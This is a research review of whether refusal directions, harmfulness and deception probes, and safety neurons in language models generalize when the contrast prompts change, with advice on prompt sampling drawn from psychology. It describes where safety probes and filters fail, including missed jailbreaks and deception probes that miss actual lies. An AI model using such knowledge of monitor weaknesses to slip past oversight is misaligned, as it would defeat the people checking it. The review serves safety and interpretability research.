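Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested transfer across 17 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Most of the malicious prompts are attacks, such as instructions hidden in an email to hijack an AI agent, and only 920 come from AdvBench and HarmBench. Fomin used leave-one-source-out tests, training a probe on every dataset but one and testing it on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing, and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

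Part of the gap comes from pooling scores across probes. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so they have no AUC of their own, and Fomin pooled the scores from all the probes before calculating one. Because each probe has its own scale, a harmful prompt scored by one probe can end up below a harmless prompt scored by another, even if each probe would rank the two correctly. The best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. The six datasets with both kinds of prompt avoid this problem. Their separate AUCs ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the direction transferred poorly to some sources and almost perfectly to others.

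At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts when AdvBench was left out of training, but only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts when HarmBench was left out. The results for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters were similar, at 97.7% and 45.5%. When Fomin left out both datasets together, the average hit rate for the smaller model fell from 71% to 45%. The good result on AdvBench may therefore have depended on training with HarmBench, a similar dataset.

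Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Using raw activations, it was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. For the 11 single-class datasets, recognizing the source is enough to get the label right. Deleting the 16 directions that best identified the source lowered average transfer accuracy by 1.75 points, though accuracy rose 21 points on one dataset and fell 34 on another. Deleting random directions changed almost nothing. Information about source and harm seems to overlap in the activations, so researchers cannot simply remove the source information without losing some of the information about harm.

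### Measuring the two errors separately

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) separated threshold errors from direction errors. For each of five models, Schwarz computed a difference in means from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, all without final punctuation, then set the threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench prompts. On new AdvBench prompts and XSTest's safe prompts, AUC was at least 0.996 in every model. On 70 pairs of prompts matched by topic, AUC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86.

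Schwarz then kept the direction but chose a new threshold, using some of the matched pairs to set it and the rest to test it. The next table shows the average of the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless requests blocked, so guessing would give 50%. The middle column is calculated from Schwarz's counts.

| Model | Error with original threshold | Error with new threshold |
|---|---|---|
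| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 49% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 37% | 23% |

A better threshold removed between a third and a half of the error. It could not remove the rest because many harmless requests scored higher along the direction than harmful requests on other topics. Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. The direction was therefore sensitive to something close to harm, but scores often differed more between topics than within pairs.

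Other kinds of classifier trained on the same prompts made a different type of error, blocking no more than 21% of the harmless requests but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. When Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs instead, the error fell to between 4% and 11% in the three models tested. The activations therefore contained information that training on the AdvBench and Alpaca prompts had not isolated, though part of the improvement may come from reading a different layer and token position.

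Even in the matched pairs, the harmful and harmless prompts differed in vocabulary. A classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUC of 0.535 on the pairs, close to chance, when trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, but 0.955 when trained on other matched pairs. Language models wrote the pairs and Schwarz alone labelled them, so the wording of the harmful and harmless versions may differ in consistent ways that real requests would not.

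At the original thresholds, the directions flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, but 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in the matched pairs. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the same XSTest prompts. This difference between the studies fits the inference about sentence type, because Schwarz's harmful training prompts were commands and XSTest's prompts are questions, but the studies also used different methods to read the activations. Whatever the cause, a low false alarm rate on XSTest does not show that a probe will pass harmless requests that resemble its harmful training prompts.

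### Appending a classification instruction

Wang and colleagues also asked three models directly whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were harmful. The models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, so they could tell these prompts apart even when a probe on their activations could not. Probes might therefore work better on activations taken after the model is asked whether the prompt is harmful.

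*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested this on 13 benchmarks and three model families. David and Fomin appended a short instruction to each prompt, asking the model to classify it as malicious or benign, and trained probes on the activations at the end of the instruction. For comparison, they tried two other additions: the same instruction with the meaningless labels A and B, and an unrelated remark about the ocean. They left one dataset out of training at a time and ranked its malicious prompts against a shared pool of harmless ones. The table shows the average change compared with appending nothing.

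| Measure and appended text | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, unrelated remark | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| AUC, labels A and B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| AUC, malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| Hit rate at 1% false alarms, labels A and B | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Hit rate at 1% false alarms, malicious or benign | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

Meaningless labels improved AUC, a measure of overall ranking, about as much as meaningful ones. At a threshold that allows only 1% false alarms, which is closer to how a company would use a filter, meaningful labels improved the hit rate much more on Llama and somewhat more on Gemma. A small difference in AUC can hide a large difference in hit rate because AUC averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use.

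The instruction helped most where transfer was weak. On HarmBench, AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.91 for Llama and from 0.85 to 0.92 for Gemma. On AdvBench, AUC was already about 0.98 in all three models without the instruction.

David and Fomin also tested directions without training a classifier. They computed a difference in means from all but one of the malicious sources and used it to rank prompts from the remaining source against the harmless pool. With nothing appended, AUC was 0.93 for Llama, 0.96 for Qwen and 0.74 for Gemma. Appending any of the texts raised Gemma's AUC to about 0.93, so the request to classify cannot be the main reason for the increase. With the classification instructions appended, the average cosine similarity between Gemma's directions from separate sources rose from 0.18 to 0.90.

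These results weaken the claim that directions from one collection cannot work on another, but they provide less evidence about whether the directions represent harm. The labels A and B contain no information about harmfulness, so the activations must already have contained something that separates malicious collections from harmless ones. But the harmless pool was mostly ordinary chat and instructions, and in the test of directions it supplied both the harmless average and the harmless test prompts. A direction that represented any departure from ordinary chat could therefore pass this test on many malicious sources. The shared pool also raises the cosines, as it did for the refusal directions in the previous section. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness. Testing the same probes on Schwarz's matched pairs would be a better way to find out whether they do.

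### Deception probes with different instructions

Researchers who build deception probes have varied the contrast itself. They usually instruct a model to be honest or deceptive, follow either instruction with the same factual statement, and train a probe to identify the instruction from the model's activations. The contrast comes from the pair of instructions, and the factual statements are interchangeable.

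In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes, varying the instruction pair, facts, layer and tokens. In a Gemma model, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, the choice of facts 2.5% and the choice of layer 2.7%. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These percentages depend on how varied the chosen pairs were, but they suggest that a researcher who adds hundreds of facts to one instruction pair learns little about how the probe would perform with another pair.

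A probe trained on the standard pair of prompts, which tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had an AUC of 0.984 on one test set and 0.374 on another. Its average across ten test sets was 0.689. The best single alternative pair, chosen on separate validation prompts, raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each test set raised it to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues chose these pairs after seeing the test results, so they treat that figure as an upper bound. They recommend matching probes to the kind of deception a developer is worried about.

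The labels in these experiments also don't always match whether the model lied, because a model can receive a deceptive instruction and still make a true statement. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested probes of this kind on a model's own answers in a game, leaving out one wording of the instruction at a time. The probes did not consistently rank actual lies above truthful answers.

### Probes in production

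Companies already use probes despite these weaknesses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs failed when the input changed from short prompts to long ones. New designs worked on long prompts, but to generalize broadly they also had to be trained on diverse data. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

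Whether a probe outperforms other filters depends on the type of prompt. At a false alarm rate of 3%, Fomin's probe caught 64% of plain harmful requests from datasets it wasn't trained on, while LlamaGuard, a model trained as a safety filter, caught 97%. But the probe caught 56% of jailbreaks, which use role-play or other tricks to get around a model's safety training, and LlamaGuard caught only 29%. Kramár and colleagues got the best accuracy with little extra computation by combining their probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier.

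## Do the same safety neurons appear when the prompts change?

A single neuron may be no easier to interpret than a direction or a probe, even though those combine thousands of activations. Early evidence comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), in which Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to work out what neurons represent by reading the sentences that activated them most in several datasets. A neuron could appear to encode one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. They attributed this partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

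Researchers select safety neurons with contrast prompts, so new prompts may give them a different list of neurons.

### How researchers select neurons

Most methods rank neurons by one of three scores. The simplest is the activation difference, a single neuron's difference in means, often divided by its standard error to give a t statistic. The second is the neuron's weight in a probe. The third is the effect of an intervention, such as how much the model's output changes when the researcher disables the neuron.

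These scores can disagree even on the same prompts. Suppose two neurons respond identically to every prompt, and either one is enough to make the model refuse. Both have the same large activation difference. A probe might split the weight evenly between them or give most of it to one. If only one neuron is disabled, the other still triggers a refusal, so both would rank near the bottom on the third score.

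Studies also define "neuron" differently. It can mean a unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, one of the numbers that a layer passes to the next, or a row of a weight matrix. So a figure like "the top 1% of neurons" means different things in different studies.

### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of agreement between two selections is the Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one. Two selections of 100 neurons each that share 50 contain 150 distinct neurons, so their Jaccard overlap is 50/150, or 33%.

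Some overlap occurs by chance. If each selection is a random fraction p of N neurons, about p²N neurons will be in both and 2pN − p²N in at least one. The expected overlap is roughly

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

For random selections of 5% of the neurons, this is 0.05/1.95, or about 2.6%. For selections of 1% it is 0.5%, and for selections of 30% it is 17.6%.

Other studies report the share of neurons in one selection that also appear in the other, which gives a higher number than Jaccard overlap for the same result. If two selections are the same size and have a share s of their neurons in common, their Jaccard overlap is s/(2 − s), so a share of 66% corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 49%.

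### Two harmful datasets and one harmless dataset

The best evidence that safety neurons are stable comes from NeST, the method that selects neurons by probe weight. Behrouzi and colleagues selected neurons in ten language models using one harmful dataset, CatHarmfulQA, and then repeated the selection using another from the LLM-LAT project. The Jaccard overlap between the two sets of neurons averaged 90.2% and was at least 83.9% in every model. NeST keeps only neurons whose weights are more than three standard deviations above their layer's average. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 0.13% of neurons meet that threshold, and the overlap expected by chance is below 0.1%.

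However, Behrouzi and colleagues changed only the harmful prompts and used the same reasoning problems as harmless prompts both times. A shared harmless set can inflate the overlap between the selected neurons, just as it inflates the cosine between directions. A neuron that responds more to everyday topics than to reasoning problems could appear in both selections without responding to harm. Behrouzi and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect general recognition of harm and refusal, but their test cannot rule out this alternative. They could check by replacing the harmful prompts with ordinary questions and counting how many of the same neurons NeST selects.

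A second result makes the 90% hard to interpret. When Behrouzi and colleagues kept the prompts the same and changed only the random seed used to train the probe, the overlap averaged 76.8%. In nine of the ten models, changing the seed altered the selection more than changing the harmful dataset did. They attribute the 76.8% to neurons near the threshold, but a new dataset should also move such neurons in and out of the selection.

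A likely explanation is that the tests on both datasets used the same seed. When a probe has more weights than training prompts, many sets of weights separate the prompts perfectly, and training may end at one close to its random starting point. Two probes with the same starting point could then give large weights to the same neurons for reasons unrelated to the prompts. A fairer test would change the seed, the harmful prompts and the harmless prompts together.

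### Neurons for different topics

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, did not need a separate harmless dataset. They compared each harmful prompt with a copy in which they swapped neighbouring letters in the key words, turning "methamphetamine" into "metahmphetamine". People can still read the misspelled word, but the model splits it into different tokens and is less likely to recognize it. The researchers scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two versions by how strongly its output favours words that begin a refusal over words that begin an answer.

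Removing the top 50 of the 350,208 feed-forward neurons in Qwen3-4B, selected using 16 harmful prompts, reduced the model's preference for refusal words by 64%. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by only 0.2%. The selected neurons mostly affect how the model refuses. Without them, the model changed the form of its response to 80% of the 520 AdvBench prompts, usually from a stock refusal to a warning about illegality, but it complied with only 3.

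Prompts of the same kind selected mostly the same neurons. Two random halves of a prompt set gave lists with 47 of 50 neurons in common, a Jaccard overlap of 89%. With prompts about suicide, the share in common fell to 66%, and the neuron that ranked first on the general prompts fell below rank 500. Removing the 50 neurons selected with the general prompts made the model refuse more clearly on 7 of 17 suicide prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of these neurons soften the model's phrasing. Seventeen prompts are too few to establish this, but the result suggests that a neuron that supports refusal on one topic may have a different effect on another.

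The effect of removing the highest-ranked neurons also depended on the prompts. On the original 16 prompts, removing the top two reduced the preference for refusal by about 14%. On 200 HarmBench prompts, removing the top ten reduced it by only 1.8%, but removing all 50 reduced it by 56.6%. The full set therefore generalized much better than the top-ranked neurons alone. The choice of refusal words affected which neurons were identified even more than the topic did. When an entirely different word represented refusal, only 30% of the neurons were the same.

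In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between topics. They selected rows of weight matrices by comparing matched harmful and harmless prompts in five domains. In Qwen3-8B, the rows selected for hate and crime had a Jaccard overlap of 44.5%, and those for medical and legal requests 28.7%. The overlap between these two groups was at most 13%. All these values are well above chance, but a researcher who used only prompts about hate would miss most of the rows selected for legal requests.

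### Neurons for different languages

Language is another source of variation. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, selected safety neurons separately in English and in other languages, including Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. They scored each neuron in the attention layers by how much the model's output changed when they disabled it. They took the top 3% for harmful prompts and discarded any that were also in the top 3% for ordinary prompts.

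Between 91% and 95% of the neurons selected with ordinary prompts were also selected with harmful prompts. A method that used only harmful prompts would therefore have selected mostly general-purpose neurons. Discarding these leaves about 0.15% to 0.3% of all the neurons examined. Many of those left may lie close to the 3% cut-off, where a different sample of prompts could easily add or remove them.

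Disabling the remaining neurons still raised the rate of harmful answers by 26 to 37 percentage points in two models, averaged across languages, while disabling the same number of random neurons changed it by less than 3 points. A stricter control would disable other neurons with similarly high scores, since most random neurons have little effect on anything.

Each language shared a different subset of its safety neurons with English. Disabling only these shared neurons raised the rate of harmful answers in the other languages by 6 to 12 percentage points. The researchers call this comparable to the effect of disabling all of a language's safety neurons, but it is only about a sixth to a third as large. The harmful prompts were translations of one another, so differences in topic cannot explain why different neurons were selected for each language, although uneven translation might. Selecting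 neurons with English prompts alone would miss many that affect refusals in other languages.

Training the neurons that NeST selected reduced successful attacks from an average of 44.5% to 1.1%, but this drop doesn't by itself confirm that they were the right neurons. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained only the English safety neurons they had identified in a Llama model, harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 30.2% to 0.2%. Training an equal number of random neurons achieved most of that improvement, reducing harmful answers to 5.2%.

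### Localizers borrowed from brain imaging

A localizer is a short experiment that finds a brain region by comparing its responses to two kinds of stimuli. Researchers then study how that region responds in other experiments. The method has the weakness that the 2017 reanalysis of brain-imaging data exposed, but in a language model, researchers can also disable the selected units and observe the effect.

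In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a localizer designed to find the brain's language areas. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the strings. In ten models, removing even the top 0.125% of units harmed performance on language tests far more than removing random units did. With the top 1% removed, Mistral-7B completed "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool", whereas with random units removed it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

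The selected units also responded more strongly to sentences than to made-up words when the researchers tested new examples of both. This is good evidence that the units are not specific to the original 480 stimuli, though it does not show how many of the same units a second selection would have found. The method was much less reliable for other abilities. Disabling the selected units reduced performance more than disabling random ones in only three of ten models for mathematics, and in four of ten for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe.

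In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested theory of mind and mathematics in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. To select units for theory of mind, they compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. Removing the selected units did not harm performance significantly more than removing random units. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did significantly more damage than removing the selected ones. Removing the units selected for mathematics also harmed performance on theory-of-mind tasks more than removing the units selected for theory of mind.

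Ten stories of each kind may be too few. A rule that keeps the top 1% always selects some units, even if the model does not distinguish between the two sets of stimuli. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters has 131,072 units of the kind that these studies examine. With ten stimuli in each set, about 1,300 of them would have a t statistic above 2.55 by chance, enough to fill the entire top 1%. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which a unit must also pass a significance test that corrects for multiple comparisons. The researchers select units separately with each of four collections of stimuli, and then with all four together.

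### Syntax units and new sentences

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested whether selected units recur and whether they matter. They used 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 syntactic phenomena. For each phenomenon, they split the pairs in half and selected the top 1% of units from each half. Averaged across seven models, the two selections shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% expected by chance.

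They also repeated the procedure using only grammatical sentences, randomly labelling half of them as ungrammatical. The overlap was then only 1.03%, so the high overlaps do not come from units that are unusually active or variable under any contrast. The same control would be useful for safety neurons.

Removing the selected 1% of units reduced accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model. Removing 5% of units reduced accuracy by an average of 15.2 points for selected units and 12.7 for random ones, which means that much of the drop in accuracy came from the number of units removed.

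The two halves contained different sentences, but the same automatic method generated both. Larger changes to the contrast reduced the overlap. Selections for different subject-verb agreement phenomena shared 40% of their units on average. Selections for agreement in English and Russian shared 10%, and those for English and Chinese shared 2.2%, not far above chance.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how consistent the selected units were for a phenomenon and how much removing them reduced performance on it.

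### Stable rankings that fail a causal test

Eswar and colleagues examined this gap between stability and causal importance more directly by comparing seven ways of ranking rows of weights. Four were baselines that ranked rows randomly, by the size of their weights, by average activation, or by Wanda, which combines weights with activations. Two were attribution methods, which estimate how much each row contributes to the model's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation does this by tracing an output score back through the layers, and integrated gradients does it by adding up the output's sensitivity along a path from a baseline input to the real one. The seventh was a consensus of the two attribution methods.

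First, they ranked the rows of Llama-3.1-8B using 8 ordinary texts and again using 128. They then deleted the 30% of rows that the 128-text ranking rated least important and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. If the ranking is good, perplexity should rise only slightly.

| Ranking method | Jaccard overlap, 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity after deletion |
|---|---|---|
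| Wanda | 98% | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 93% | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 76% | 98 |
| Consensus of the two attribution methods | 73% | 66 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64% | 830 |

The two most stable methods were by far the worst at identifying rows the model could do without. They probably measure properties of a row that hardly change from one text to another, such as the size of its weights. All the overlaps are somewhat inflated because the 8 texts were among the 128.

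The researchers then adapted the methods to find rows that steer the model towards complying with harmful requests. Deleting those rows should make the model refuse more often. With the attribution methods, the refusal rate for prompts about hate and crime rose to between 82% and 95%, but with average activation, the rate for hate prompts fell from 49% to 12%. Deleting random rows from the same layers gave a refusal rate of 27% for hate prompts, compared with 81% for deleting the rows chosen by relevance propagation.

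Only about 6% to 11% of the rows selected by one attribution method were also selected by the other (a Jaccard overlap of 3% to 6%), yet deleting either selection made the model refuse. So, like right angles between directions, a low overlap between selections from two prompt collections does not prove that the model handles the two kinds of request differently.

Changing the neurons selected with one collection of prompts and counting refusals on another tests generalization more directly than measuring overlap does. When Eswar and colleagues deleted the rows that the attribution methods had selected for hate or crime, the effect generalized to SorryBench, which they had not used for selection, and the model refused 76% to 98% of its harmful requests. But the model also refused more of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, which are harmless but often refused by models. That refusal rate rose from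 30% to between 57% and 88%.

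## How should contrast prompts be chosen and varied?

Most studies have reused existing prompt collections, so researchers found out only afterwards what else separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. They could identify many of these differences before running a model. One general practice, which psychologists call stimulus sampling, is to use many varied examples of a category so that a result does not depend on a few of them.

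### Defining the population

A researcher should first write down which requests the conclusion should cover. "Harmful requests" is too vague to sample from. "Single English messages that ask a general chatbot for help with a crime" is narrower, but anyone can check whether a prompt fits it. The description should also specify which harmless requests matter, because scanning all of a company's traffic is a different task from distinguishing burglars' requests from crime novelists' requests.

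Next comes a list of what varies within the population.

| What varies | Examples |
|---|---|
| Type of harm | Injury, financial loss, hatred of a group |
| Topic | Medicine, computing, housing |
| Sentence form | Question, command, story |
| Length | One line, one paragraph |
| Language | English, Tamil, French |
| Register | Slang, technical terms, misspellings |
| Source | Dataset, template, author, generator |

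A prompt's type of harm overlaps with its topic, but researchers can vary the two separately. Joad and colleagues did this by keeping the topic of their prompts the same and changing the reason for refusing. The aim is to sample across the whole list, so that harmful and harmless prompts contain the same mix of everything except harm.

Pooling the existing collections does not achieve this. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) sorted ten earlier datasets into 44 categories of unsafe request. Fraud, hacking, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily overrepresented, while self-harm, crimes against animals and leaks of personal data were scarce. Many categories had too few usable prompts for a balanced set, so the paper added newly written ones until each category had ten, for a total of 440.

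They also made 20 variants of every prompt. According to the list in *MAGIC* (2026), six variants change the style (such as slang, dialect, technical terms and question form), five add a persuasive argument, four encode the text and five translate it. The 8,800 variants contain only 440 distinct requests. A researcher who uses the slang versions also needs harmless prompts in slang, because otherwise the difference in means will include the effect of slang.

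Careless sampling can produce an unbalanced set of prompts even from a balanced collection. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied how attaching an image to a request affects refusals. Its first 100 borderline prompts came from the top of a file in *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), an over-refusal benchmark built from ten categories of sensitive request. The file was sorted by category, so all 100 prompts concerned deception or harassment. Zhang and colleagues found the mistake themselves, reported it, and repeated the measurement with 30 prompts from each category.

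### Why a few examples are not enough

*Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) explains what goes wrong when one example represents a category. It describes a hypothetical researcher who believes that people with longer first names seem more intelligent. Participants judge the same essay, but some believe Fred wrote it and others believe Mirajoul did. Any difference in their judgments could come from the number of syllables, the ethnicity each name suggests, or something else about those two names. The result might not generalize to other names, and the experiment might not be measuring the effect of name length at all.

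Their second case comes from real studies of how jurors judge child witnesses, which had reached contradictory results. Children seemed less credible than adults in some studies, equally credible in others, and more credible in still others. Most of these studies compared one child with one adult reading the same script, and a few used two of each. Wells and two colleagues then used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven people rate each witness. Credibility varied much more within age groups than between them. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, so the earlier results mostly reflected the particular people each study used.

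Using two or three examples per category helps only a little. Suppose children and adults are equally credible on average. If two children and two adults are ranked by credibility, the groups can be ordered in six equally likely ways, and in two of these both members of one group outrank both members of the other. An experiment with enough jurors would therefore find a clear but spurious difference a third of the time. With k examples per category, the chance that one group completely outranks the other is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose k items from 2k.

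| Examples per category | Chance of complete separation with no real difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.8% |

The same arithmetic applies to datasets. If a researcher compares two harmful datasets with two harmless ones on a measure unrelated to harm, there is a one-in-three chance that both harmful datasets will score higher than both harmless ones or that both will score lower.

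A small sample can even reverse a real difference, which Wells and Windschitl call a diametrical error. Even when they shifted the adults' ratings upwards until the two groups overlapped by only about half, one randomly chosen child would outrank one randomly chosen adult 10.7% of the time.

A few examples don't show how much a category varies. One example gives no estimate of the spread. If the category follows a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true spread runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the observed spread with two examples, and from about 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. Someone who has tried two sources of harmful prompts therefore can't tell whether sources differ a little or a lot.

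Researchers tend to overlook how narrowly a study samples its stimuli when they describe the stimuli by category. Wells and Windschitl e-mailed psychologists a description of a study in which a man and a woman asked strangers for directions, and invited them to list its flaws. Fewer than 15% of the faculty members pointed out that the study needed more than one man and one woman. When the description named the two people as Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, 63% did. Safety papers could likewise name their datasets. "This direction separates AdvBench from Alpaca" makes the weakness much easier to see than "this direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones".

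Psychologists disagree about how many stimuli are enough. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that the field has worried too much about numbers and too little about whether stimuli work for the hypothesized reason. He thinks five to ten well-chosen stimuli can be more than enough to check this. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations in which detecting smaller effects may take more than 100. Both figures may be right, because ruling out a rival explanation is a different task from measuring a small average difference. Psychologists usually limit the number of stimuli because participants get tired, which doesn't apply to a language model. Hundreds of prompts are easy to run, so the main limit is the number of independent sources and topics.

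### Three kinds of harmless prompt

A direction is the difference between two averages, so the harmless set determines what the subtraction removes. Researchers have three main options. General prompts, such as the Alpaca instructions that Zhong and Li used, cover everyday subjects. Topic-matched prompts cover the same subjects as the harmful ones, as in the harmless half of JailbreakBench. Look-alike prompts, such as those in XSTest and OR-Bench, sound alarming but are harmless.

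| Harmless set | What the subtraction removes | What it leaves in besides harm |
|---|---|---|
| General | Whatever nearly all requests share | Topic, alarming words, refusal |
| Topic-matched | Topic | Alarming words, most of refusal |
| Look-alike | Many alarming words, and refusal where the model refuses the look-alikes | Topic, the rest of refusal |

All three also leave in any difference in source, length or sentence form that the researcher has not controlled.

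Harmful and harmless prompts matched by topic can still differ in vocabulary, as Schwarz's pairs showed. Look-alike prompts share words but can differ in topic, as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person" do. A direction can therefore correctly classify one kind of harmless prompt and fail on another, as when probes flagged many of XSTest's safe questions.

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a safe prompt can resemble an unsafe one, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions and historical events. To avoid near-duplicates, they varied the vocabulary and syntax and never tested the same double meaning twice. But every prompt is a single English sentence, and only 150 of the 200 unsafe prompts are paired with one safe prompt. The other 50, about discrimination and privacy, are each paired with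 two. They acknowledge that the coverage is narrow and warn that a model can do well on XSTest without being strong in general.

The refusal column of the table is the hardest to predict because refusal depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues measured how often four commercial models refused each kind of harmless prompt. These are the rates for prompts without an image.

| Model | General | Topic-matched | Look-alike |
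|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 3% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 11% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 11% | 16% |

The look-alikes here are the unbalanced set of 100 about deception and harassment. Open models refused similar prompts at rates ranging from 4% for Pixtral-12B to just over 50% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Subtracting the same look-alikes would remove almost no refusal from one model's direction and a great deal from another's. A researcher comparing the two directions might conclude that the models represent harm differently, when they differ only in how often they refuse the harmless prompts. Recording whether each model refuses each prompt before computing a direction would reveal this difference.

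No single set of contrast prompts isolates harm, so a good design includes topic-matched prompts both with and without alarming words. General prompts are also useful for testing because they make up most of what a deployed filter receives.

### What matching costs

Matching the harmful and harmless prompts removes unwanted differences between them, but it also makes the remaining difference smaller. The sampling error does not shrink in proportion, so noise makes up a larger share of the result.

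Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Let each prompt's activations lie at a typical distance of 10 from the average of its set, with 32 prompts per set. The error in the difference between the averages then has a typical length of 10 × √(2/32) = 2.5. If the unmatched difference has length 10, its cosine with the direction that unlimited prompts would give is about

10 / √(10² + 2.5²) = 0.97

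If matching reduces the difference to length 1, the cosine falls to

1 / √(1² + 2.5²) = 0.37

Scaling the direction to unit length makes it longer but no more accurate. Restoring the cosine to 0.97 would take 3,200 prompts per set.

Pairing recovers some of the loss because two prompts about the same burglary share much of what makes them unusual, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. If this removes 80% of the variance in the differences, the error with 32 pairs drops to 1.12, the cosine rises to 0.67, and 640 pairs are enough to reach 0.97. Matching the two sets only by topic, without individual pairs, does not provide this benefit.

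The matched direction may still estimate the harm direction better, despite its noise. If the unmatched difference has length 10 and matching isolates a harm component of length 1, the unmatched direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the harm direction. Adding more prompts does not change this.

In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) reports that matching prompts by topic made the difference about ten times smaller and that the resulting direction had little effect on refusal. The test covered only one small model and ten test prompts.

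Pairs can also differ in ways their writer did not intend. Simonsohn reanalysed a study that used 20 pairs of short stories to test whether people find it more acceptable to reveal a secret wrongdoing when it was intentional. In the pair with the largest effect, a man cuts himself either on purpose, to cope with emotional pain, or by accident while chopping vegetables. Readers may have favoured revealing the self-harm to get him help rather than to have him punished. Similarly, changing a request about suicide prevention into one about suicide methods may add distress as well as harm, and a direction computed from such pairs could activate on messages from distressed users who ask for nothing dangerous.

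### Opposite results from balanced sets

Even careful matching leaves a choice among many possible sets. Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019), in *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, measured how much that choice can matter. In their data, about 30 people had tried to recognize each of 1,081 short English words through background chatter. Earlier studies had reported that a word is harder to recognize if it has a high clustering coefficient, meaning that many of the words that sound like it also sound like one another. Those studies compared a list of high-coefficient words with a list of low-coefficient words, balanced on properties such as how common the words were.

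Liben-Nowell and colleagues looked at the recognition scores and then searched for balanced lists of 50 words that would give the most extreme results. One pair of lists showed a strong positive effect of clustering and another showed a strong negative effect. Within each pair, the lists matched closely on word frequency and on the number of similar-sounding words, so a reader who checked the usual table of averages would have found nothing wrong with either pair.

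They then had a program pick balanced lists at random 5,000 times, without using the scores. Clustering had a significant effect in only 105 runs, 64 in one direction and 41 in the other. Analyses of all 1,081 words also found no effect of clustering. The effect of word frequency, which exists in the full data, was significant in 73% of the runs, and the effect of the number of similar-sounding words in 54%. Random selection therefore removed the bias but missed real effects in many runs, which is why Liben-Nowell and colleagues recommend larger sets.

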